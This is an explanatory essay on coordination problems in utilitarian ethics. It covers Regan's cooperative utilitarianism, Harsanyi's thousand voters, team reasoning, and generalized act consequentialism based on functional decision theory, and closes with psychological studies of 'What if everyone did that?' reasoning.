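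Perhaps Whiff should treat Poof as equally likely to push or not, since he has no information either way. The expected value is then (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0), or 5, for pushing and (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 6), or 3, for not pushing. If Poof reasons in the same way, both push. But this works only because of the numbers in the table. Suppose the total were 5 rather than 0 when Whiff alone pushes. Whiff would still push, since his expected values would be 7.5 for pushing and 3 for not pushing. Poof's would be 5 for pushing and 5.5 for not pushing, so he would not push. The total would be 5, less than the 6 they would get if neither pushed.

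Whiff might argue instead that Poof, as an act utilitarian, will do whatever is best given Whiff's own choice, so Poof will push if and only if Whiff does. Whiff would then be choosing between totals of 10 and 6. Regan replies that Poof may act rightly without being disposed to match whatever Whiff does. If Poof is going to leave the button alone regardless, Whiff's pushing would reduce the total to 0. Whiff's argument requires each person's choice to determine the other's, although neither can influence the other. Someone could say that influence isn't necessary when two people reason exactly alike, as a person and her perfect copy would, but that changes how act utilitarians have usually counted the consequences of an act.

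An agreement to push would not remove the second equilibrium, just as the promise to play tennis did not. It would probably be enough in practice, because Whiff should push if he thinks Poof is more than 37.5 per cent likely to push. Regan's example therefore gives friends little reason to worry about dealing with act utilitarians, but it shows that something besides everyone's acting rightly explains any success they have.

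Some act utilitarians, including Peter Singer, have proposed giving each person a share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan tests this with a project that needs at least 60 of 100 people. Anyone who doesn't take part can do 1 unit of good alone. Suppose the project is worth 110 units and 99 people have already joined. The last person would get a hundredth of the credit, or 1.1 units, so on this view she should join, even though her help is useless. Now suppose the project is worth 50 units and 59 people have joined. One more person would get a sixtieth of the credit, or about 0.83 units, so on this view she should work alone, even though joining would secure all 50. Sharing credit doesn't help with the buttons either. If neither person pushes, each gets credit for 3 units, and either would get nothing by pushing alone.

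### Rules that depend on the other person

A rule utilitarian who judges rules by what happens when everyone obeys them can easily say what Whiff and Poof should do. The best rule requires both to push, and if both obey, the total is 10. But if Poof is selfish and won't push, the rule still requires Whiff to push, and the total is 0 when it would have been 6 if Whiff hadn't pushed either. This is a small example of Parfit's ideal world objection.

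The natural fix is to make the rule conditional: "Push if the other person pushes, and otherwise don't." But in this case that rule requires the same acts as act utilitarianism, and Whiff and Poof obey it whether both push or neither does. Like the rule for Smith's three factories, it has no single value when everyone obeys it, so one can't say whether it is the best rule.

A cleverer code has different rules for each of them. It requires Poof to push whatever happens, and Whiff to do whatever Poof does. They can both obey it only by pushing, so its value is 10. A code with their roles reversed is just as good. If neither pushes, Whiff has obeyed the first code and Poof has obeyed the second. A theory that requires each person only to follow one of the best codes therefore implies that both acted rightly, although the total is again 6.

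These objections don't apply directly to Brandt or Hooker, who judge a code by what happens when most people accept it. They never claimed that people who obey the best code will always do the most good possible. Hooker's duty to prevent disasters would also release Whiff from pushing if enough were at stake. For smaller losses, they would say that a simple code people can rely on is worth an occasional wasted effort. That position is reasonable, but it gives up the guarantee Regan was looking for.

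### What a theory would have to guarantee

Regan defines three properties that a utilitarian might want a theory to have. He calls the first two PropAU and PropCOP, but plainer names are easier to remember:

- *Individual success:* anyone who satisfies the theory does the most good she can, given what everyone else does.
- *Group success:* if everyone satisfies the theory, they do the most good that they could do together.
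- *Adaptability:* whichever people satisfy the theory, and however many there are, those people do the most good that they could do together, given what everyone else does.

Act utilitarianism has individual success but not group success, and the reverse is true of the simple rule telling Whiff and Poof to push. An adaptable theory has both, because if everyone satisfies it, the whole population does its best, and whenever a group does its best, no member could have done better by changing only their own act. Adaptability also applies when only some people satisfy the theory. If two people in a group of three are willing to help and the third isn't, an adaptable theory guarantees that the willing pair won't end up in the worse of two equilibria.

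By a traditional theory, Regan means one that people satisfy just by doing the right acts, such as pushing or not pushing, whatever their motives and however they reach their decisions. He proves that no theory of this kind can be adaptable:

1. Suppose that a traditional theory is adaptable, and that Poof doesn't push.
2. Anyone who satisfies an adaptable theory does the most good he can, given what others do. So Whiff can satisfy it only by not pushing.
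3. The theory must leave Whiff some way to satisfy it, and all that matters to a traditional theory is whether he pushes. So if he doesn't push, he satisfies it.
4. In the same way, if Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies the theory by not pushing.
5. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory. But they produce 6 units when they could have produced 10, so the theory isn't adaptable after all.

The proof uses only individual and group success, so no traditional theory can have even those two properties together. This rules out any attempt to improve act utilitarianism, or rule utilitarianism based on compliance, just by changing which acts it requires.

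The third step can fail if a theory requires something besides the act. In Regan's deliberately silly example, a person must not push if the other doesn't, but must also think of a higher number than the other is thinking of. Whiff and Poof can't both do this, so they can't both satisfy the theory when neither pushes. The example shows that an adaptable theory must also address what goes on in people's heads.

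In a discussion of *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a blog post about Regan's book, a reader objected that the proof looks at the wrong people when it judges theories. The reader argued that someone choosing a theory to live by should ask how well people do when they work out what it recommends and act on it, not when they merely happen to comply with it. That seems right as advice about choosing a theory, but act utilitarianism, understood as a criterion of rightness, includes no method for working out what to do. An act utilitarian who accepts the objection therefore has to add one, and Regan thinks this is exactly what utilitarians have left out.

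### Cooperating with whoever else is willing

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, asks each person to do two things:

1. Identify the other people who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences.
2. Do your part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate, each recognizes this and pushes. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is the only cooperator, so he leaves his button alone and secures 6 units. If both leave their buttons alone out of selfishness, neither satisfies the theory, because neither was willing to cooperate. Even a selfish Poof who pushed by mistake would not satisfy it, although the result might be the best possible.

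Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in 1936. He thought that before following a useful practice that many people ignore, a person should check that it would still do enough good if only conscientious people followed it. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this as circular or self-contradictory. His objection is understandable. To cooperate, Whiff must correctly judge whether Poof is cooperating, which depends partly on whether Poof has correctly judged Whiff.

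Regan avoids the circle with a longer procedure. Each person starts by treating all the others as possible cooperators and removes those who can't be relied on to act on their conclusions. She then works out the best plan for those who remain, removes anyone who made a mistake at an earlier stage, and works out the plan again. Each check concerns only earlier stages, so nobody has to know the answer before starting. The people who complete the procedure correctly finish together, with the same plan.

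Hardly anyone could go through all this before deciding whether to save water. Regan says that in practice people should estimate roughly how many others are willing to help and do their part in the best plan for that many. This is sensible advice, but a person who follows it may easily fail to satisfy the theory, which requires her beliefs about the others to be true. Regan points out that act utilitarians often can't tell which act their theory requires either.

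The theory has more trouble with a case in which Poof is willing to cooperate only if Whiff believes Poof is unwilling. Whatever Whiff believes about Poof's willingness will then be false, so Whiff can't satisfy the theory, and it seems unfair to require the impossible. Regan admits he isn't sure how best to answer this, although he expects such cases to be rare.

He also imagines a mad telepath who will blow up a department store if Whiff uses the cooperative procedure, so that using it would do far more harm than good. Telling people just to do whatever act the procedure would have selected, without using it, might avoid this harm but would still allow a total of 6, as the proof implies. If Whiff and Poof are both selfish and neither pushes, each has done the act that the procedure would have selected, given the other's selfishness.

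So every theory fails in some cases. A traditional theory fails in cases like the buttons, and a theory that also tells people how to decide fails when deciding that way has bad enough effects. Regan prefers his own theory because failures of coordination are common, while cases like the mad telepath are rare. An act utilitarian who relied on rules of thumb would also have a problem if a telepath objected to those rules. Regan's argument is good if finding out who will cooperate usually takes little effort compared with the benefit, which seems likelier for a neighbourhood's water supply than for a minor favour.

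Some problems have more than one best plan. In another of Regan's examples, the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. The best plan is for one person to push, but it makes no difference which. Smart suggested for a similar case that each person should choose at random, using whatever probability would be best for everyone to use. Here each would push with a probability of 0.8, for an expected total of (0.64 × 3) + (0.32 × 4), or 3.2. That is slightly better than if both pushed for certain, but well short of 4. Cooperative utilitarianism requires the two to settle on the same plan, but they still need a way to do so.

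Cooperative utilitarianism improves what well-meaning people achieve together, but it never forbids an act that an act utilitarian would require. It therefore also leaves McCloskey's and Ross's objections unanswered. Because the theory is adaptable, anyone who satisfies it does the most good she can, given what everyone else does. So a surgeon must kill her patient if the secret killing really would do the most good, and a customer must not pay the carpenter if he has a slightly better use for the fee.

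### A thousand voters

Harsanyi thought that rule utilitarians would handle group problems better, and in 1980 he illustrated this with a vote. A thousand people favour a very useful measure, but it will pass only if all of them vote for it. Voting is slightly inconvenient, and nobody can find out what the others are doing. Harsanyi argued that an act utilitarian would vote only if she was "reasonably sure" that all 999 others would, so one doubtful person would be enough to defeat the measure.

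His explanation is that the two kinds of utilitarian are solving different problems. According to *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, both try to maximize total well-being, but an act utilitarian takes the strategies of all other utilitarians as given, while a rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy. In symbols:

- Act utilitarian: choose *s* to maximize *W*(*s*, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)
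- Rule utilitarian: choose *s* to maximize *W*(*s*, *s*, …, *s*)

Here *W* is total well-being, *s* is the strategy a person is choosing, and *t*₂ to *t*ₙ are the strategies of the other utilitarians, which she can't change. A rule utilitarian considers only two possibilities, that everyone votes or that everyone stays at home, so she votes.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz checked Harsanyi's claim about act utilitarians in *Consequentialism and voting* (2014). Suppose that voting costs each person 1 unit and the measure is worth 2,000 units in total. If everyone votes, the group gains 2,000 and loses 1,000. Now consider one voter. If all 999 others vote, her vote gains 2,000 units at a cost of 1. If anyone else stays at home, her vote costs 1 unit and achieves nothing. If *q* is the chance that all the others vote, then voting is better when:

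(*q* × 1,999) − ((1 − *q*) × 1) > 0

This is true whenever *q* is above 1 in 2,000. So an act utilitarian who is almost certain that the measure will fail should still vote, and Harsanyi was wrong to say that she must be reasonably sure of success.

But a 1 in 2,000 chance is harder to reach than it sounds, because all 999 people must turn up. If they decide independently, each must be about 99.2 per cent likely to vote. If each is only 99 per cent likely, the chance that they all vote is about 1 in 23,000, and she should stay at home. So she has to be very confident that each of the others will vote, even though she doesn't have to be confident that the measure will pass.

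In a comment on Schwarz's post, the philosopher Arif Ahmed asked what would happen if everyone did this calculation and knew that the others were doing it too. There are two obvious equilibria, in which everyone votes or nobody does. Ahmed pointed out a third, in which each person votes with a probability of:

*p* = (1/2,000)^(1/999) ≈ 0.992

At that probability, the chance that all 999 others vote is exactly 1 in 2,000, so each person has no reason to prefer either voting or staying at home. About 992 people vote each time, and the measure passes about once in 2,000 attempts. The expected total is a loss of about 991 units, whereas the group would lose nothing if everyone stayed at home. Equilibrium turnout is lower when the measure is more valuable. If it were worth 20,000 units, each person's probability of voting would be about 0.990.

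This equilibrium would probably not last. Each person would have a reason to vote if people came to expect a turnout slightly above 99.2 per cent, and a reason to stay at home if they came to expect one slightly below. The more serious risk is that nobody votes, because each person correctly expects the others not to. Schwarz is tempted to say that rational people should expect one another to aim for the best equilibrium, but he concedes that standard decision theory doesn't require this, so it is an extra assumption, which the case of Whiff and Poof also needs.

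Schwarz also points out that always voting can be a mistake. If someone will probably be ill or forget, a group whose members always try to vote does worse than one whose members never try. If each of 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unable to vote, the chance that all of them vote is only about 37 per cent. The expected benefit of everyone trying is then about 735 units and the expected cost is 999, for a loss of about 264.

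This counts against a rule that people should always vote, but not against Harsanyi's method. A rule utilitarian who knew about the risk of illness would compare losing 264 units with losing nothing, and would choose a rule of staying at home. Act utilitarians could do worse. If each expected all the others to try to vote, each would be right to vote, because a 37 per cent chance of securing 2,000 units easily outweighs losing 1. They would then all try to vote, even though they would be better off if none of them did.

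### Asking what we should do

Harsanyi's rule utilitarian considers only what happens if everyone does the same thing, but many groups need their members to do different things. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden gives an example with two footballers. One has the ball and must immediately pass it left or right, and the other must run left or right to meet it. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance if they choose differently.

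Suppose their coach has told them before the match to go right. The player with the ball might object that right is a good choice only if his teammate goes right too, and that the coach hasn't given his teammate a reason to either. The coach would think he was missing the point, since she was speaking to both of them. Sugden explains that the player is asking, "Given what I expect him to do, what should I do?", while the coach was answering "What should we do?"

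Philosophers and economists call asking the coach's question team reasoning. Each person works out which combination of acts would be best for the group, and then does her part in it. The footballers go right, Whiff and Poof push, and the thousand voters go to the polls if the measure is likely enough to pass. In the case where exactly one person should push, each person has a different part. Sugden traces the idea to Hodgson, who used a game like the footballers' to show that rule utilitarianism differs from act utilitarianism. But team reasoning isn't a moral theory, since the footballers could use it even if all they wanted was a bonus for winning.

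Team reasoning alone doesn't help people choose between two equally good combinations of actions. In an example from the philosopher David Gauthier, a traveller from Leicester has arranged to meet someone off her train in London in 1910. Too late, they realize that two trains arrive at the same time at different stations. Either station would suit them, as long as they both choose it. Gauthier suggests that they might choose the Midland Railway's train, because both know that the Midland runs more trains on the route. This makes the choice stand out, though it doesn't make the station a better place to meet. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point, and he thought it rational for people to use any clue that each expects the other to notice. Two people could also use a focal point to decide which of them should push a button, for example if one was standing nearer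 to it.

A more basic difficulty is that people can be wrong about whether they are in a team. If the second footballer hasn't listened to the coach and always runs left, the first should pass left and take the 10 per cent chance. If he instead followed a rule that both players go right, he would pass to nobody. He can avoid this only if he first finds out whether his teammate is reasoning in the same way. Under Regan's theory, Whiff has to find out the same thing about Poof.

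## Changing the decision theory instead of moving from acts to rules

Whiff and Poof would both push their buttons if they were perfect copies of each other and each counted on the other to choose as he did. Act utilitarians have not usually reasoned like this, because neither person's choice causes the other's. In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, the philosophers Preston Greene and Benjamin Levinstein argue that act utilitarians should reason this way. Under their proposal, act utilitarians still judge acts one at a time, but use a different decision theory to count each act's consequences.

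### Where free riding comes from

Molly thinks Stephen would be a better president than Leopold for people in general. Suppose Stephen's victory would increase total well-being by 1,000,000 units, the nuisance of getting to the polls would reduce Molly's by 1 unit, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of voting is only 0.1 units, so an act utilitarian has to conclude that Molly should stay at home. If enough of Stephen's supporters are in her position and reach the same conclusion, he loses.

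Many people would ask Molly, "What if everyone did that?" In 1955 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued from this question that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, nobody ought to do it. Act utilitarians reject Singer's argument, but they can accept Hare's weaker requirement to judge similar situations alike. They can say that any other supporter of Stephen may stay at home too, provided that person's vote is equally unlikely to matter.

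Greene and Levinstein point out that an expected-utility version of act utilitarianism has two parts, an account of what is good (total well-being) and a decision theory, which combines values and probabilities into a choice. Eggleston (2017) explains in *Decision Theory* that moral philosophers borrowed the second part from a field that is mostly about non-moral choices. Smart used decision theory only to say which acts are rational, since he thought an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right. Jackson made rightness itself depend on expected value, and the new proposal follows him.

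Utilitarians have improved their theory before by borrowing from decision theory. The advice to choose whichever drug will probably turn out best needs an exception for drugs that might kill, and another for drugs like R. Drug R has a 60 per cent chance of doing very slightly better than drug Q, but a 40 per cent chance of making the patient much itchier and giving him daily headaches. Expected utility replaces all these exceptions with one formula.

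Greene and Levinstein think that rule utilitarians keep adding exceptions to their theory. Rule utilitarians first asked what would happen if everyone followed a rule. That test would forbid sitting in a canoe, since it would be a disaster if everyone sat in the same one, so they asked instead what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. They also lowered "everyone" to 90 per cent to allow for punishment, replaced compliance with acceptance, and added a duty to prevent disasters. Each change answered a real problem, so the list doesn't show that the theory is mistaken, but it is a good reason to see whether a different decision theory could solve the same problems more simply.

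### Three ways to read "if"

Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability *if* the person does the act, and decision theorists disagree about what this "if" means. Ignoring it leads to bad decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that whether he passes depends on whether he studies.

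The three main theories count different kinds of dependence:

- Evidential decision theory: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)
- Causal decision theory: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *s*) × U(*a*, *s*)
- Functional decision theory: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*D* = *a* □→ *s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is the act and *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, the facts that combine with the act to produce an outcome. U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of that outcome. The vertical bar means "given that", and the arrow means "if this were so, then that would be so". *D* = *a* means that the person's decision procedure outputs *a*.

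An evidential decision theorist counts everything that the act would be evidence for or against. A causal theorist counts only what the act would cause. A functional theorist counts those effects and also whatever else depends on the output of the person's decision procedure, such as the choices of other people who use the same procedure. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out functional decision theory in 2018.

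Suppose that people who take vitamins get less kidney disease, but only because a certain gene both protects the kidneys and makes people want vitamins. Good health is worth 10 units, disease is worth 1, and vitamins cost 1. The probability that you have the gene is 60 per cent given that you take vitamins and 40 per cent given that you don't. An evidential theorist calculates:

- Taking vitamins: (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 0) = 5.4
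- Not taking them: (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 1) = 4.6

So she takes them. A causal theorist replies that you either have the gene or you don't, and either way you are 1 unit better off without the vitamins. A functional theorist agrees, because nobody's genes depend on the answer a decision procedure gives. Most philosophers also think buying the vitamins would be a mistake.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

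Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about what Aomame should do when she and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect, and Aomame cares only about how much money she gets.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Aomame cooperates | $5 each | Aomame $0, twin $10 |
| Aomame defects | Aomame $10, twin $0 | $1 each |

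Let *c* be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as Aomame. If she cooperates, she gets $5 when they match and nothing when they don't. If she defects, she gets $1 when they match and $10 when they don't:

- Cooperating: 5*c*
- Defecting: *c* + 10(1 − *c*) = 10 − 9*c*

Cooperating is better when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Psychological twins should match far more often than that, so an evidential theorist cooperates.

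A causal theorist doesn't use *c*, because nothing Aomame does can affect what happens in the other room. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates, which is the same whatever she chooses. Cooperating is worth 5*p* and defecting is worth 10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + 4*p*, so Aomame should defect however likely her twin is to cooperate. The causal theorist agrees that a person who cooperates will probably find that her twin has cooperated too. But cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce one.

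A functional theorist cooperates because she treats her twin's choice as depending on how she decides, not because cooperating would be good news. Aomame doesn't cause her twin's choice, but the two of them are like computers running the same program. Whether the program's answer were "cooperate" or "defect", both machines would give it.

The same reasoning applies when Aomame is less sure about the other player. Greene and Levinstein suppose that she plays against Randolf, who picks at random between causal and functional decision theory. With probability *q*, he uses the functional theory and chooses as she does. Otherwise, he defects. If she cooperates, she can expect 5*q* dollars. If she defects, so does he, and she gets $1. She should therefore cooperate if *q* is above 1/5. This is much lower than 5/7 because she can no longer get the $10 for defecting while the other player cooperates.

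An act utilitarian would cooperate in Aomame's place under any of the three theories. If each dollar is worth one unit of well-being, the total is 10 if at least one of them cooperates and 2 if both defect, so cooperating never lowers the total and raises it by 8 if the twin defects. The twin dilemma shows how the decision theories differ, but it is a problem for selfish people. Act utilitarians have trouble in cases like the buttons and Molly's vote, where people who all want the best result may still fail to bring it about.

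### The vote, the boycott and the beach

Greene and Levinstein call their theory *generalized act consequentialism*. An act is right if it has the best expected consequences, as before, but functional decision theory determines what those are. Harsanyi's rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will choose the same strategy. A generalized act consequentialist assumes this only about linked agents, whose decisions vary with hers because they reason alike, and takes everyone else's actions as given.

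Suppose that Molly has 50,000 linked agents among Stephen's supporters, counting herself, and that he needs about 30,000 of their votes. If they all vote, his chance of winning rises by 50 percentage points, which is worth 500,000 units. Their trips to the polls subtract 50,000 units, so Molly should vote. If there are only 50 linked agents, the chance that their votes decide the election is roughly 50 in ten million. That chance is worth 5 units, but their trips subtract 50, so she should stay at home.

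Jimmy occasionally enjoys DB Cola, but its maker, LexCorp, powers its factories with a mine that exposes local people to dangerous chemicals. Digging less would help nobody, because the mine's presence is enough to make people ill, and LexCorp will stop only if a boycott makes mining unprofitable. An ordinary act utilitarian sees no harm in buying one can. A generalized act consequentialist asks what would happen if all the customers who decide as Jimmy does refused to buy. If there are 40,000 of them, each can is worth 1 unit to the person who drinks it, and closing the mine is worth 500,000 units, then refusing is right if their boycott has more than an 8 per cent chance of closing the mine.

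Greene and Levinstein accept that if Jimmy has only 100 linked agents, the boycott is hopeless and he should buy the cola. A consequentialist who asks "What if everyone did that?" must accept that the answer may be "nothing bad". The theory does not support the view that giving money to a company that poisons its neighbours is wrong whether or not refusing would do any good.

The last case is a beach covered in pebbles. Taking one does no harm, but if visitors took a great many, the beach would be ugly and its wildlife would suffer. Suppose that the beach can spare 1,000 pebbles, that each is worth 1 unit to whoever takes it, and that ruining the beach would lose 50,000 units. If 200 linked visitors want a pebble, they may all take one. If 20,000 do, taking one each would gain 20,000 units in total but lose 50,000, so each should leave the pebbles alone. A visitor who had assumed the smaller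 number should therefore stop taking pebbles on learning that the beach has become this popular.

This also gives a defender of "What if everyone did that?" an answer to Lyons, who argued that a full description of crossing a lawn must include how few other people are crossing. Under the generalized theory, a person leaves out only the choices that depend on how she decides.

Linked agents don't always have to do the same thing. In one example, Umberto is deciding whether to have children. He thinks that his decision is linked to those of half the population, and that there will be an environmental catastrophe if more than a third of that half have children. A decision procedure that told all of them to have children would lead to the catastrophe, while one that told none of them to would deprive many people of something they badly want. Greene and Levinstein suggest that he should have children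 only if his desire for them is stronger than that of two-thirds of the agents linked to him.

This is a sensible answer, and a simple rule that everyone should do the same couldn't give it. But Umberto may easily convince himself that he is in the top third. If half of his linked agents do the same, the catastrophe happens even though each of them sincerely follows the theory. If Umberto knows how much people tend to overestimate their own claims, the theory can allow for this by setting a stricter standard, such as the top fifth. Choosing that standard means predicting what people will do when they try to follow a principle, which is much the same task as the rule utilitarian's.

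### Why the evidential version goes wrong

An evidential theorist also cooperates with a twin and often votes, so an act utilitarian might prefer evidential decision theory, which is older and better known. Greene and Levinstein raise two objections and illustrate both with Molly.

Suppose she believes that voters will probably turn to Stephen only if a depression is already on its way. His victory wouldn't cause the depression, but it would be a sign of one. Let the depression cost 200 units and Stephen's victory be worth 10, and say that a depression is 90 per cent likely if he wins and 10 per cent likely if Leopold does. If Molly votes, this is evidence that people like her are voting and that Stephen has a 60 per cent chance. If she doesn't, his chance is 40 per cent. Leaving aside the cost of her trip, an evidential theorist calculates:

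- Voting: (0.6 × 10) − (0.58 × 200) = −110
- Staying at home: (0.4 × 10) − (0.42 × 200) = −80

The overall chance of a depression is 0.58 if Molly votes and 0.42 if she stays at home. On this reasoning, she should stay at home to avoid bad news about the economy, which is absurd. For a functional decision theorist, the chance of a depression is the same whatever she decides, and she has a reason to vote.

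The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that the philosopher Ellery Eells developed for evidential theorists: a person who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that her choice would give her. If Molly knows she is inclined to vote for Stephen, she has already learned whatever this implies about the economy. But Eells used the argument to show that evidential theorists should make the same choices as causal theorists. If it works for Molly, it presumably works for Aomame too, and she no longer has a reason to cooperate with her twin. The reply therefore removes what made the evidential theory attractive to someone worried about free riding.

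The other objection applies when Molly is certain that Stephen's other supporters will vote. Her staying at home would then be no evidence that they won't vote, so an evidential theorist lets her free-ride. A functional theorist asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave the answer "stay at home". The agents linked to her would then stay at home too, however sure she is that they will vote.

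Greene and Levinstein think people who ask "What if everyone did that?" really reason this way, because such people want to do their part even when others are certain to do theirs. That seems true of many people. But anyone who shares Podgorski's objection to judging acts by imaginary worlds will raise it again here, since Molly gives up her afternoon because of a defeat she knows will not happen.

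### Who counts as linked

Hardly anyone has a psychological twin, so anyone applying the theory to real people needs to know how similar two decision procedures must be before one person's choice depends on the other's. Greene and Levinstein add a parameter for this, which they call *sim*. At one extreme, Molly is linked only to exact copies of herself, and at the other, to everyone who makes any decision at all. In between, she might be linked to Stephen's supporters who are wondering whether to bother voting, or to all potential voters.

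They admit that nobody has worked out the technical details of how one procedure's answer depends on another's. They see it as an advantage that moral philosophers can set *sim* wherever it best matches their convictions about when people should generalize. People who ask "What if everyone did that?" seldom mean everyone, and *sim* can represent whichever group they have in mind.

This is a reasonable account of what people mean by the question, but it is much less satisfactory in a theory of which acts are right. Molly should vote if she has 50,000 linked agents and stay at home if she has 50, so a philosopher who sets *sim* to match her own convictions about voting has decided the case before calculating anything. Greene and Levinstein criticize Hooker for his arbitrary figure of 90 per cent, but he at least uses the same figure for every rule.

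A defender could reply that *sim* should track how alike people's reasoning really is, which we don't yet know. The twin dilemma is convincing because the twins do reason alike. But if *sim* tracks reasoning, the theory may hardly ever apply. Most of Stephen's supporters vote out of habit, loyalty or a sense of duty, and have never compared decision theories. They share Molly's situation but don't decide as she does, and it is hard to see why her conclusion should affect theirs. The vote and boycott examples need a large group of people in similar circumstances, but functional decision theory gives a reason to count only those who reason alike.

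Some economists get similar results by changing what people care about. Alger and Laslier (2021), in *Homo moralis goes to the voting booth*, describe a person who asks how well she would do if each other person did the same as her with some probability κ (kappa). With two people, her utility is:

U(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

Here *x* is her strategy, *y* is the other person's and π is her own payoff. In Aomame's dilemma, if κ is above 1/5, such a person cooperates even with someone who is sure to defect, and if κ is above 5/9, she cooperates with someone who is sure to cooperate.

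Alger and Laslier show that this can matter in an election even when κ is well below 1. Suppose that 45 per cent of voters support candidate B, 30 per cent support A1 and 25 per cent support A2, and that supporters of A1 and A2 both prefer either of these candidates to B. If everyone votes for their favourite, B wins. A supporter of A2 considers what would happen if a share κ of A2's supporters switched to A1. If κ is above 0.6, A1 would overtake B, so she switches.

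This voter differs from Harsanyi's because she counts only her own payoff and imagines only some of the others copying her. She also differs from Molly, at least in principle, because kappa measures how much weight she gives to an imagined situation, whereas *sim* is supposed to represent whose choices depend on hers. But once a philosopher sets *sim* by her moral convictions, it serves nearly the same purpose as kappa, which makes it harder to claim that only the decision theory has changed.

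### Whether this improves on judging by rules

Apart from the arbitrary 90 per cent, Greene and Levinstein have two main complaints about rule utilitarianism. The first is that moral codes change too slowly. Suppose the best code for today's children lets people take pebbles from the beach because it gets few visitors. Two generations later the beach is crowded, but people still feel free to take pebbles, and they ruin it. A rule that depended on the number of visitors would avoid this, but more complicated rules are harder to teach. The same problem arises for private jets, which do little damage when there are few people to fly in them.

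A rule utilitarian can answer that a code doesn't need separate rules for pebbles and jets. It can include a general rule against taking something from a shared place when the place would be ruined if everyone who wanted to did the same. This is Singer's question turned into a rule, and people could apply it as conditions changed. It would be harder to learn than "Don't steal", but parents already teach something like it when a child picks flowers in a park.

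Their other complaint is that rule utilitarians no longer address the question they set out to answer. When Molly asks what would happen if everyone stayed at home, she is thinking about the people who could vote today, not about how hard it would be to teach the next generation to stay at home. This is a fair criticism of anyone who defends Hooker's theory as an account of that question. But Hooker defends it mainly by its fit with our moral convictions, and considering the difficulty of teaching rules improves that fit.

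### Whether people really ask "What if everyone did that?"

Psychologists have tested whether people judge acts in this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something. It would be a disaster if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone felt free to become one, so the judgment depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it permissible.

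In the main experiment, 20 people on holiday fish in the same lake, and a powerful new hook comes on the market. The fish will be fine if fewer than three people use it, but will die out if more than seven do. One of the 20, John, wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. Some participants read that the other 19 had no interest in catching more fish. The rest read that all 19 would like to use the hook but had decided not to because they were worried about the fish. John's use of the hook would do no harm in either version. Yet 76 per cent of participants thought it acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44 per cent did when everyone was. The researchers counted about 600 people's answers, after excluding nearly 400 people who failed questions about the story.

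Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants simply took other people's restraint as a sign that using the hook was wrong. They wrote two versions in which everyone else was interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing. When the hook could wipe out the fish, 51 per cent of participants accepted John's using it. When it couldn't harm the fish however many people used it, 93 per cent did. In a further experiment, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out, but participants still judged him more harshly when many others were interested (42 per cent accepted his act, against 71 per cent). So they were considering everyone's welfare, not only John's own interests.

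Participants who changed their answers were not reasoning like causal or evidential theorists. John's choice has no effect on the others, and since he is certain what they will do, it isn't evidence about them either. A generalized act consequentialist who counted all 20 people as linked would give the same answers as these participants, and so would a rule utilitarian who asked what would happen if people accepted a rule permitting the hook. The experiments varied how many people wanted the hook and how much harm it could do, but not how similarly John and the others reasoned, which functional decision theory treats as important.

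Many participants didn't generalize. When Levine and colleagues had 350 people each judge six versions of the story with different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent accepted John's act every time and 18 per cent rejected it every time. Only 27 per cent varied their answers, and they mostly switched from acceptance to rejection once enough people were interested to destroy the fish. The researchers also told children aged four to eleven similar stories, such as one about taking a stone from a path. Most of those who heard two versions gave the same answer to both. Of the rest, 26 were stricter when other children also wanted a stone, and 11 were stricter when they didn't.

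In these experiments, participants learned from the story how many hooks would kill the fish. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would work out such consequences for themselves. Participants watched clips of a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue. On some of the 39 maps, everyone could have gone straight to the water without getting in each other's way, while on others they would have blocked a narrow path. One group of 49 people judged whether leaving the queue was acceptable, and another 50 judged what would happen if everyone felt free to leave it. Both the actual effects of leaving and these imagined effects helped to predict the moral judgements. In one clip, the character who left slightly improved the total result, but participants still condemned him, apparently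 because the path would have jammed if everyone had done the same.

A later study, *How universal is universalization?*, used a video game to test 2,652 people in 20 countries. It found the same kind of reasoning in every country, though it was stronger in some than in others. *On Injunctive Norms* (Juan-Bartroli, 2025) combines this reasoning with the pursuit of one's own payoff to predict which acts people will consider socially appropriate, and tests the predictions in a laboratory.

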